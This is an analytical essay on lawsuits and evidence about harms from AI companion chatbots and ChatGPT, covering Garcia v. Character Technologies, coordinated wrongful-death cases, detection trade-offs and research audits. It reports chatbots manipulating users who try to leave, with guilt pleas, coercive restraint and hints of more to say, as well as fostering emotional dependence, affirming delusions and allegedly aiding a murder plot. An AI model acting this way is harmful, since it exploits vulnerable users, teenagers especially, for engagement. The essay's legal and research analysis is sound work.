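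A third claim was for negligence per se, in which the breach of a statute replaces other proof of carelessness. Garcia cited a Florida law against simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. Neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation could violate that law, so Conway let the claim continue. Goldman doubts the claim could have succeeded, partly because the law requires a particular state of mind.

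The idea that breaching a statute proves carelessness could become more important as harm lists take effect. If a court applied it to a chatbot statute, a family could point to a listed output, such as a chatbot telling a child that it was human. The family would still have to prove causation and damage. Whether a court would accept the breach as proof of carelessness depends on the state and the wording of the statute.

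Conway also allowed a claim for unjust enrichment, based on Sewell's subscription fees and the personal data the company had used to hold his attention and improve its models. Goldman points out that almost every business keeps customers' data to encourage them to return, so this reasoning could apply far beyond chatbots.

Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not allow Garcia to amend it. The claim requires extreme and outrageous conduct, which Conway observed typically involves offensive physical contact in Florida, whereas Sewell's interactions all took place through electronic devices. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, it was directed at Sewell, and Garcia, his mother, had not been present.

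This tort seems to describe emotional manipulation better than the others, so its failure is a real limitation. A Florida court that followed Conway would probably reject the same claim in the goodnight example, however calculated the chatbot's pleas were. Claimants are likely to do better by arguing that the manipulation was a defect or carelessness that led to further injury.

### Google's role

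Google argued that it could not be liable because it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway allowed Garcia to pursue claims that Google was liable as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting the wrongdoing.

A component supplier is liable in Florida if its component is defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Conway said it would not be enough that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and supplied computing power without which the product would not have existed.

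Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Ignoring warning signs is not enough. Conway thought Google's internal reports on the dangers of LaMDA, the language model Garcia said the app was built on, could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Twitter did not aid terrorists merely by letting them use its platform. Conway considered Garcia's case different because Twitter was open to everyone, while Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

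Goldman worries that under this approach, any company that lets others build products on its language model could be strictly liable for any harm those products cause. Such companies might then offer only their own chatbots, which would concentrate the industry further. The concern is reasonable if the model itself is defective. But much of Conway's reasoning depended on unusually close links between Google and Character Technologies, and a company that sold the same access to every customer would have a better defence. Goldman adds that the evidence might have led to a different conclusion, since Google or Character Technologies could have fixed the problems that the researchers raised.

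A supplier could therefore be sued under general law even where a chatbot statute does not cover it. For instance, Connecticut's exemption for companies that supply models does not obviously protect them from an ordinary product liability suit.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Character Technologies listed this first among its grounds for dismissal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Conway described it as an argument about users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller defend the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer.

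The defendants still had to show that the output was speech. They compared the characters with those in video games, and conversations on the app with those on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway wrote that they had not explained *how* a chatbot resembled these things, and that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and social networks' choices about what to publish because those choices are themselves expressive.

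Conway compared Character.AI's output to the AI decisions that Justice Barrett had discussed in *Moody*, which may not reflect any person's expressive choice. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She left the question open and could have held that it was speech after seeing the evidence.

Free speech advocates objected to Conway's ruling. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal before the trial court finished the case, and FIRE supported the request. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that putting words together to convey an intelligible message is the essence of speech, and that people keep their protection when they use new technology to do it. In its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and says the question was too important to leave for years while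 the case continued. The think tank AEI warned that developers would be less willing to build generative AI tools if Conway went on to decide that chatbot output was not speech and other courts agreed.

Goldman is equally critical of Conway's remark about words, because speech consists of words strung together. Goldman thinks Conway should have asked who the speaker was, which the defendants had obscured by relying on users' rights instead of claiming the output as their own expression. Goldman also cites an Illinois ruling that rejected claims over the game platform Roblox. The judge thought that "addictive" might just mean engaging, and that expression does not lose protection because it is effective.

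According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia's lawyers argued before the order that the First Amendment protects speech, not a machine's text predictions, and that even if the output was speech, it would not protect outputs this harmful. After the order, Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) described the central issue as whether the language model was a defective product that foreseeably harmed young people. Garcia told the Senate that an adult who sent a child the same sexual messages would be in prison.

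The critics are more convincing on the narrow question of whether a chatbot's output is speech, because people read it as language and it can inform or persuade them like any other text. But a ruling that the output was speech would not have ended Garcia's case. The law imposes liability for some speech, including fraud, and a claim about missing age checks does not depend on what the chatbot said. The Roblox ruling is a greater obstacle to claims about dependence, because a court would have to distinguish manipulation from conversation that people simply enjoy.

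### The settlement

The case settled on confidential terms in January 2026, so no court decided whether Character.AI was defective, whether the company was careless or whether the app caused Sewell's death. The order remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts may consider but do not have to follow.

The settlement also means that no jury weighed the evidence in public. Garcia had testified that her lawyers had seen the last messages her son wrote, but she was not allowed to see them because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets.

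### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

By then, many families were suing OpenAI. One of the first cases was *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in San Francisco in August 2025. That November, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, which had both represented Garcia, asked California's courts to coordinate eight cases, including *Raine*, under one judge. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it.

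Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists twelve cases in the group, officially Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Coordination prevents judges in different counties from reaching inconsistent decisions on the same questions. It also delayed the cases, because Murphy paused all twelve and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. Conway's earlier ruling was on a challenge of this kind.

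The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that ChatGPT was designed to make people psychologically dependent on it. Their petition names five features: a memory that stores intimate details, human mannerisms that suggest empathy, flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. The research supports the allegation about flattery better than the one about memory, and constant availability may be a benefit as well as a danger. A defect with no obvious value to users, such as a failure to respond to signs of a crisis, would be easier for the lawyers to argue.

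The proceeding included about two dozen suits at the time of a July 2026 hearing, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected the total to reach at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Swift expects the litigation to last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now manages the cases, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of cases at 33 on December 1.

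#### Product or service

A central dispute, which Conway also faced, is whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. The families respond that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects.

Each side can cite a 2023 decision by a court in California, and Conway mentioned both. A state judge found that Facebook was more like a service than a product, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms or similar features might be products. A federal judge hearing claims over social media addiction examined the platforms' functions individually and held that some were similar enough to physical goods to support a product claim. The second approach suits the families better because it lets a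 court consider a feature such as a missing age check without deciding whether ChatGPT as a whole is a product.

If OpenAI won this argument, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still sue for negligence. They would then also have to show that OpenAI was careless, for instance by releasing a model without reasonable tests.

#### The Habib case

A recent addition to the group shows how hard it can be to separate design from ideas. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who liked art and photography. His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

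The family alleges that Mathias began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. According to the complaint, the chatbot took on the role of a philosophical mentor after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, and it raised existential questions unprompted. The family says that when he later expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. He died in April 2026.

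OpenAI could argue that much of this complaint concerns philosophy that a 15-year-old could also find in a library. A court that separated the app from its ideas, as Conway did, might well agree about the discussion of Stoicism. The family has a stronger design claim about what happened after Mathias spoke of suicide, because a provider can design a chatbot to respond to a crisis whatever the topic. They could also argue that the chatbot acted as a mentor because of a design choice, but they would have to show that this behavior came from OpenAI's training and not just from the subject being discussed.

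### Claims over violence

Some plaintiffs are suing over harm to people who never used the chatbot. *Lyons v. OpenAI*, in federal court in San Francisco, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the suit because the family had another case in state court over the same deaths, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

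On April 13, 2026, Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit. A federal court can step aside for a parallel state case only in limited circumstances, and he found that the two suits did not overlap enough, partly because the harms they alleged differed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty or whether ChatGPT was defective, but a federal judge may now answer those questions separately from Schulman, and perhaps differently.

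The duty to outsiders matters most in the cases over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In April, families of people killed or injured there filed seven suits in federal court. They allege that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report the shooter, whose account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). They also claim the version of ChatGPT she used was dangerously defective.

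Further suits, filed in September, allege that officials responsible for OpenAI's public relations overrode its safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes these claims, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

OpenAI has made a different argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. That defence is harder to make if a company's own staff have already flagged an account.

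These cases matter for emotionally engaging AI mainly because they could establish when knowing about a risk obliges a company to act. If a court holds that a company must act on warning signs in its own systems, the same reasoning might apply to the maker of a companion app whose records show a child using it for longer every night. But a shooting is a far more serious and specific danger than dependence, so the duty might not extend to dependence. A duty to report users would also affect privacy, since providers would have more reason to monitor what people confide.

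### The other suits of 2026

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen new complaints filed on October 13 and 14, eight of them by state attorneys general. Four of the five private cases, including Habib's, are injury claims in San Francisco that the lawyers expect to be added to the coordinated proceeding. The fifth is a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026), as the plaintiffs' organisation is now called, described three of the injury cases as claims that negligence led to Mathias's death and harmed two other people's mental health.

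The range of alleged injuries has also widened. In July, a man with bipolar disorder sued in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to harm himself, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by parents who say their daughter died after the chatbot gave her a plan for reducing her medication. A suit reported in November alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's false beliefs about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. That suit also accuses OpenAI of putting engagement before safety.

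The medication case concerns one piece of advice that an expert can judge against medical practice, so it does not depend on any theory of emotional engagement. The cases about delusions involve harms closer to the gradual effects that researchers have studied. A chatbot that affirms its users' beliefs every day may do little harm to most of them but serious harm to someone who is unwell. Lawyers would then argue whether the company should have designed for the ordinary user or for those most at risk.

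### Section 230

Social media companies have often defended themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a social network can usually avoid liability for a user's post. Conway did not consider the law in her order in *Garcia*.

It fits companion chatbots poorly because the provider runs, and often trained, the model that generates their replies. A provider could argue that the model learned from other people's writing, that users prompt it, and that users create the characters on some apps. Those people do contribute, but nobody else wrote the particular sentence in which the chatbot asked a child to stay.

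The defence is also hard to combine with a First Amendment argument. A company that claims a chatbot's replies as its own expression weakens any argument that someone else provided them. Goldman suggests that the defendants in *Garcia* may have relied on users' rights partly to avoid saying whether they were publishers, which kept other defences available. That position would be harder to maintain if a court asked who the speaker was, as Goldman recommends.

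A claim about a chatbot's design might avoid Section 230 even if the law covered the chatbot's words, because the company itself decides whether to check ages or to reward long sessions in training. A judge would still have to decide whether the injury came from that choice or from the messages. The same question arises over whether a chatbot is a product.

### Social media trials as a test of design claims

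The closest jury test of these arguments comes from lawsuits over social media addiction. By the start of 2026, thousands of families, school districts, attorneys general and Native American tribes had brought claims in federal court, according to Crowell & Moring's *California cases to watch in 2026*. Judge Carolyn Kuhl is overseeing many other cases in state court in Los Angeles. Courts handle such large groups of cases by first holding a few "bellwether" trials, whose results help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

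In the middle of 2026, a judge mostly refused to decide the states' federal case against Meta without a trial, as Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports. The states claimed that Meta had intentionally designed its products to be addictive. Because a judge considers the evidence at that stage, their claims had passed a harder test than the complaint in *Garcia* did. The judge planned to use an advisory jury, whose verdict would not have bound the court, but Meta reached a settlement in August. Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement may have encouraged attorneys general to sue OpenAI.

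The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because a lawyer can separate endless scrolling from a social network's content more easily than a companion chatbot's warmth from its words. But a chatbot provider usually cannot blame harmful content on other users the way a social network can.

Differences between individual cases complicate both social media and chatbot lawsuits. In August 2026, a lawyer in Los Angeles asked the court to combine the second and third bellwether trials, and Meta's lawyer replied that they were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. Chatbot cases may differ from one another even more, because each user's conversation with a companion is unique, while two teenagers on the same social network may see some of the same posts.

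## How a breach is proved

The evidence needed to prove that a chatbot provider broke the law depends on the kind of rule. Under New York's second law, one saved message telling a 15-year-old that the chatbot will be lonely could prove most of the case. California's second list requires only reasonable measures, so a set of failed tests would be better evidence than a single chat.

A duty of care raises the questions of what the provider should have foreseen and what a reasonable provider would have done. Some American courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution for which

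*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Judges rarely put numbers into the formula, but it helps to locate a disagreement. In the goodnight example, *B* is small because the chatbot could simply say goodnight. The two sides would argue about *P* and *L*, since nobody has measured how often months of bedtime pleas harm a teenager, or how badly.

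A regulator enforcing a duty of care would usually need to prove only a breach. A family suing for damages must also prove an injury and show that the provider's failure more likely than not caused it.

### Chat logs

Logs are the best evidence of what a chatbot said. In the goodnight example, they would contain every plea, and their time stamps would show how long the teenager stayed afterwards. They would not prove that the teenager stayed because of the pleas, since the chatbot pleaded every night and there are no evenings without a plea for comparison. They also would not record how much the teenager slept.

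The provider may have better evidence, because it can compare thousands of users. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that ChatGPT asked a tester to choose between two versions of a reply during a simulated mental health crisis. If a companion chatbot's provider had similarly compared goodbyes with and without pleas to stay, the results could show how much longer the pleas kept people talking.

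Families can struggle to see the logs, as Garcia did when Character Technologies called her son's last messages trade secrets. A regulator can get evidence more easily by opening test accounts and creating its own logs. Those logs may be enough to prove a breach under a harm list, but they do not show what the chatbot said to a particular child.

Logs can also help the defence. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), a discussion among three psychiatrists, Simpson expects companies to argue that users pushed past the safeguards. A log might show a user doing so for hours.

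### What the company knew

Internal documents matter most for proving that a harm was foreseeable. Frances and colleagues cite two verdicts against social media companies in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent after concluding that they knew their products were dangerous and failed to warn people. In New Mexico, a jury accepted the state's claim that Meta had concealed risks to children. Lawyers suing chatbot companies will look for similar records, such as reports of experiments on session length, complaints from users, and staff proposals for safeguards that managers rejected.

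Some of the evidence is already public. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had failed to block some content because they rated it as less serious than it was. It also said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. After publishing that, OpenAI could hardly claim it had no reason to expect failures in long conversations. The post is weaker evidence of what the company knew before publishing it.

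A risk assessment can help either side. If the provider in the goodnight example had listed dependence as a risk and then done nothing, the assessment would be strong evidence of carelessness. If the provider had left dependence out, a claimant could argue that a competent assessment would have included it. A provider that identified the risk, tested several goodbyes and chose the least manipulative would have a good defence, even if some teenagers still became dependent. Companies therefore have a reason to assess risks well, but also to describe them vaguely, because a plaintiff's lawyer may use the assessment against them in court.

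### A company's own policies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a policy on emotional reliance that separates healthy use from warning signs, such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company trains its models to encourage contact with other people in such cases. It also said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

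OpenAI's work on emotional reliance is useful evidence for a claimant. It shows that a leading provider regarded dependence as foreseeable by October 2025 and had found a way to define and test for it. It also suggests that improvement was feasible. On more than 1,000 test conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI scored its updated model as complying with its policy 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August 2025 version. These are the company's own automated scores on cases it selected for difficulty, so they do not measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

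Such figures can be hard to use in court. American federal courts do not let a claimant use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was careless or its product defective, because allowing this would discourage safety improvements. They may admit the evidence for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the rule does not cover strict liability. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect what evidence a jury sees in the coordinated cases.

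A court would normally treat a company's own policy as one sign of what is reasonable, alongside what other providers do and what experts recommend. The policy does not set the legal standard, because if breaking it automatically made a company negligent, companies would be safest promising nothing.

OpenAI has since gone further with the most acute risks. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. In tests across several conversations, the company's measures increased safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes do not cover emotional dependence, but a claimant could cite them against a provider that said it was impossible to notice a risk that builds up over weeks. The provider could answer that suicidal remarks are much easier to recognise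 than a user's gradual loss of contact with other people.

### The test of goodbyes

Even without the provider's cooperation, independent tests can establish how a chatbot behaves. De Freitas and colleagues, for instance, audited chatbots at the moment at issue in the goodnight example, when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In each of three datasets, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest.

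For the audit, the researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of the six most-downloaded companion apps. In each conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated a user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a stock farewell. Two of the researchers classified the replies and agreed on nearly all of them.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The 37% average covers only the other five apps, which gave 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000.

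The researchers then measured the effect of five of the six tactics they had found. They had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion answered with one of the tactics or an ordinary farewell. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of the 374 manipulative replies | Average stay after the reply |
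|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that press the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something to be gained by staying | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Coercive restraint | Talks as if the user needs its permission to go | 13% | 63 seconds |
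| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% | Not tested |
| Ordinary farewell | Wishes the user well | Not applicable | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies combined tactics. Replies that hinted at something more to say kept people in the conversation about six times as long as an ordinary farewell did. People stayed out of curiosity, and the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. With the other tactics, some people kept typing because they were annoyed. None of the tactics worked by making the conversation more enjoyable. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

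The audit is close to ideal evidence for enforcing a harm list. Flourish also helps to prove that a companion app can let users end a conversation, which matters under any rule based on what was reasonable. But the audit cannot show why an app pleads with its users, so it would not settle whether anyone "intended" to prolong the conversation, as Connecticut's list requires. On Character.AI, the company might also blame the user who created the character.

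The study is much less useful in a claim for damages. The plea in the goodnight example is a case of emotional neglect, which kept adults chatting an average of 26 seconds longer than an ordinary farewell did. An expert would have to explain how that effect could become an extra hour a night for a teenager. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually depends on a closer relationship than one short chat can create, so the effect might be that large with a companion the teenager has known for months. They did not test such companions.

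A further experiment suggests that a regulator relying on complaints would probably hear least about the most effective tactic. After reading a sample exchange, 1,137 adults recognised every tactic as manipulative. Pleas and restraint made them more willing to give up the app and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. Hinting that there was more to say had neither effect, though it had kept people using the app longest.

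### Benchmarks of dependence

Dependence is harder to test than a goodbye, because it develops over many exchanges. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play four adults who became steadily more attached to a chatbot over up to twelve exchanges. They tested eight models from four companies in 800 conversations, including some without growing attachment for comparison. Two AI models, one of which also played the users, scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

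The main judge rated six of the eight models as significantly more encouraging when the simulated user treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection and relied on it for decisions at the same time. The exceptions were Anthropic's two Claude models. One of xAI's Grok models told a user to "come to me first" because it was always available.

The two AI judges, however, reached different conclusions on 10 of the 24 tests that applied one kind of pressure at a time, and in seven of those they disagreed about whether the pressure had made the model better or worse. The main judge, a Claude model, gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while the second, from OpenAI, gave only 9% that score. Because the second judge gave fewer low scores to ordinary conversations, pressure had less room to raise its scores. A defendant could exploit this by hiring an expert to rerun the test with a different AI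 judge.

The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it was almost the same under both judges. Models from the same company also behaved more like each other than like models of similar size from other companies. Singh and colleagues infer that training choices matter more than size, which would help a claimant argue that a provider could have built a safer chatbot. But the benchmark includes no teenagers, and it covers models available in April 2026, while a court would want to know about the version the injured person used.

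Benchmarks also differ in what they measure. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests, in Chinese and English, whether a companion earns trust, for instance by knowing when to challenge someone instead of agreeing. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. A provider could score well on a test of warmth and badly on this one, so an expert who relies on a benchmark has to explain why it measures what the legal duty requires.

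### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

In arguing for a federal duty, Maloney cited Common Sense Media's October 2026 test, which compared ChatGPT before and after OpenAI introduced special settings for teenagers in August. The group ran more than 4,000 prompts. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the test's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service.

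ChatGPT offered one in 77% of those cases before the launch and 74% afterwards, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. The stronger criticism is that it missed about a quarter of the cases in both periods. After the launch, it also named a hotline less often, in 23% of cases instead of 33%, though it more often told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult.

The test is particularly useful as evidence because it compares ChatGPT with OpenAI's own rules for users under 18, under which the model should not suggest that it has feelings for a young user or encourage emotional dependence. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When asked whether they could talk all night, it agreed and added a note about sleep. From January, New York could treat some of these friendly replies as violations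 in themselves. Under a duty of care, a claimant would use them to argue that OpenAI had recognised a danger and not done enough to control it.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the results. The testers received no parental alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, even after up to an hour of explicit crisis talk. OpenAI says much of this testing happened before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media replies that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI specified. OpenAI also says its own, larger data shows that hotlines appeared more often for users under 18 during the period.

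A court could order OpenAI to produce that data, which would be more informative than either side's summary. The court would also hear that the model itself may have changed between July and September, so the new settings may not explain the differences, and that the testers did not measure how consistently they scored the replies. The organisation's testing institute gets some of its funding from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, according to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

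Most of these prompts tested individual replies. Common Sense Media's earlier *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often handled brief exchanges about mental health well but did much worse in longer conversations. A provider that presents only single-reply tests in its defence may therefore omit the conditions in which its product fails.

### Causation and suicide

Even a claimant who proves carelessness may fail to prove that it caused the harm. Lawyers distinguish between whether a product can cause a kind of injury at all and whether it caused the particular injury. Fraser and colleagues say that the reported deaths do not establish that companion chatbots can cause extreme outcomes. The deaths do show plausible ways in which serious harm could occur, and there may be more such cases than anyone knows, because coroners and doctors rarely record whether someone had been talking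 to an AI.

Causation is especially hard to prove in suicide cases, because suicide usually has several causes and many people who confide in a chatbot about it were already in distress. A family has to show that the person would probably have lived if the provider had acted properly. A jury can consider what the chatbot said and when if it encouraged the death, but if it failed to suggest a hotline, the jury has to imagine whether the person would have called and whether the call would have helped.

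Families also face a legal obstacle, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act and not as the legal result of an earlier wrong. Courts make exceptions, for example where the defendant had custody of the person or where the wrong caused a mental state in which the person could not control the impulse. Some courts now consider mainly whether the suicide was foreseeable, which favours families whose logs contain repeated warnings.

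A court can treat words as a cause of harm. Pierre cites a 2017 case in which a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for encouraging a friend's suicide. But she deliberately sent the messages to someone she knew. A chatbot's provider doesn't write the chatbot's messages and may not have known of the conversation.

Expert witnesses will have to take the person's history into account. Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, expects diagnosis to be fairly straightforward and causation to be harder, because little robust research exists on how chatbots affect people at different ages. A company will probably argue that heavy use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently of the chatbot. Simpson compares this with the long dispute over whether cannabis causes psychosis or people who are becoming psychotic use more cannabis. An expert can look for evidence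 of whether the illness or the heavy use came first, such as school records, medical notes from before the first chat, and changes in sleep or mood as use increased.

Experts may also disagree about what a good reply looks like. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether its models' replies were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Each side in a lawsuit could probably find a qualified expert to support it, at least when the reply is borderline.

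In cases about drugs and chemicals, some American courts have used population studies to bridge the gap between general and individual causation. If people exposed to something suffer a harm *RR* times as often as similar people who were not, the share of exposed cases that the exposure caused is roughly

(*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

The share of cases caused by an exposure passes 50% only when the exposure more than doubles the risk. If heavy chatbot use raised the risk of some injury by half, it would account for about a third of the cases among heavy users, and any one injured user would need further evidence about their own case. No study has produced a reliable figure of this kind for chatbots and suicide.

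### What the trial by OpenAI and MIT can prove

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a population study of ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

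After the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels, those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the month. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Loneliness may have led some of them to talk more, so this result does not prove that the extra time caused the harm.

The results for the features that the researchers did assign at random would partly help OpenAI. For a given amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. But the comparison between voice and text is weakened because the engaging voice also led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day against four for text. By adjusting for time,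 the researchers removed one of the ways in which the voice might have caused harm.

As a group, the participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent less time with other people. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused these changes.

None of this can establish what happened to one person. An average can hide a few people who did much worse, and the participants had a mean age of 40. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, less than a third of the teenager's use in the goodnight example. A claimant's expert could cite the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmth increased distress at parting, but it too involved adults and short daily chats.

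The trial is better evidence of foreseeability. Four OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper reporting it, which was published in March 2025. From then on, the company knew of research by its own staff linking heavy use to dependence. A reasonable provider might have investigated further, even though the cause was uncertain.

### How much detection is reasonable

Many claims depend on whether a provider should have noticed that someone was in danger. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations that included "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The figure is a share of users, although Fraser and colleagues describe it as a share of interactions. ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, so the estimate implies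 about 1.2 million people a week.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of them, the minimum Common Sense Media currently sets for recognising clear crisis disclosures, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both rates are assumptions, not measurements of OpenAI's system.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million users with signs of planning or intent | 1.14 million | 60,000 |
| 798.8 million other users | 8.0 million | 790.8 million |

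Only about one alert in eight would be correct, because people at risk are a small share of all users. For half the alerts to be correct, a detector that still caught 95% of people at risk could wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of other users. The true proportion may be lower than one in eight, because OpenAI's 0.15% figure comes from a system that allows some false alarms in order to find more real cases.

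What is reasonable therefore depends on what the provider does with an alert. Showing a crisis line to eight million people who do not need it does little harm to each of them, though teenagers who see such messages constantly may stop reading them. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT offered crisis resources in 27 of 30 conversations about ADHD where its experts thought none necessary. Calling the police or a parent by mistake eight million times a week would do real harm, including to teenagers who are not safe at home. Human reviewers could filter the alerts first, but checking 9.1 million a week at five minutes each would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers.

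A sensible provider would probably respond in stages, giving a gentle, inexpensive reply to a weak signal and having a person review a strong or repeated one. That could justify waiting for several signs before alerting a parent, but it would hardly justify silence after an hour of explicit disclosures, or taking three days from the first disclosure to alert Common Sense Media's testers.

A missed case also does not prove carelessness, since even this fairly good detector would miss 60,000 people a week. A family would have a stronger claim if the person gave clear signs in many conversations, if the provider had set the threshold mainly to avoid interrupting people, or if competitors' systems caught similar cases.

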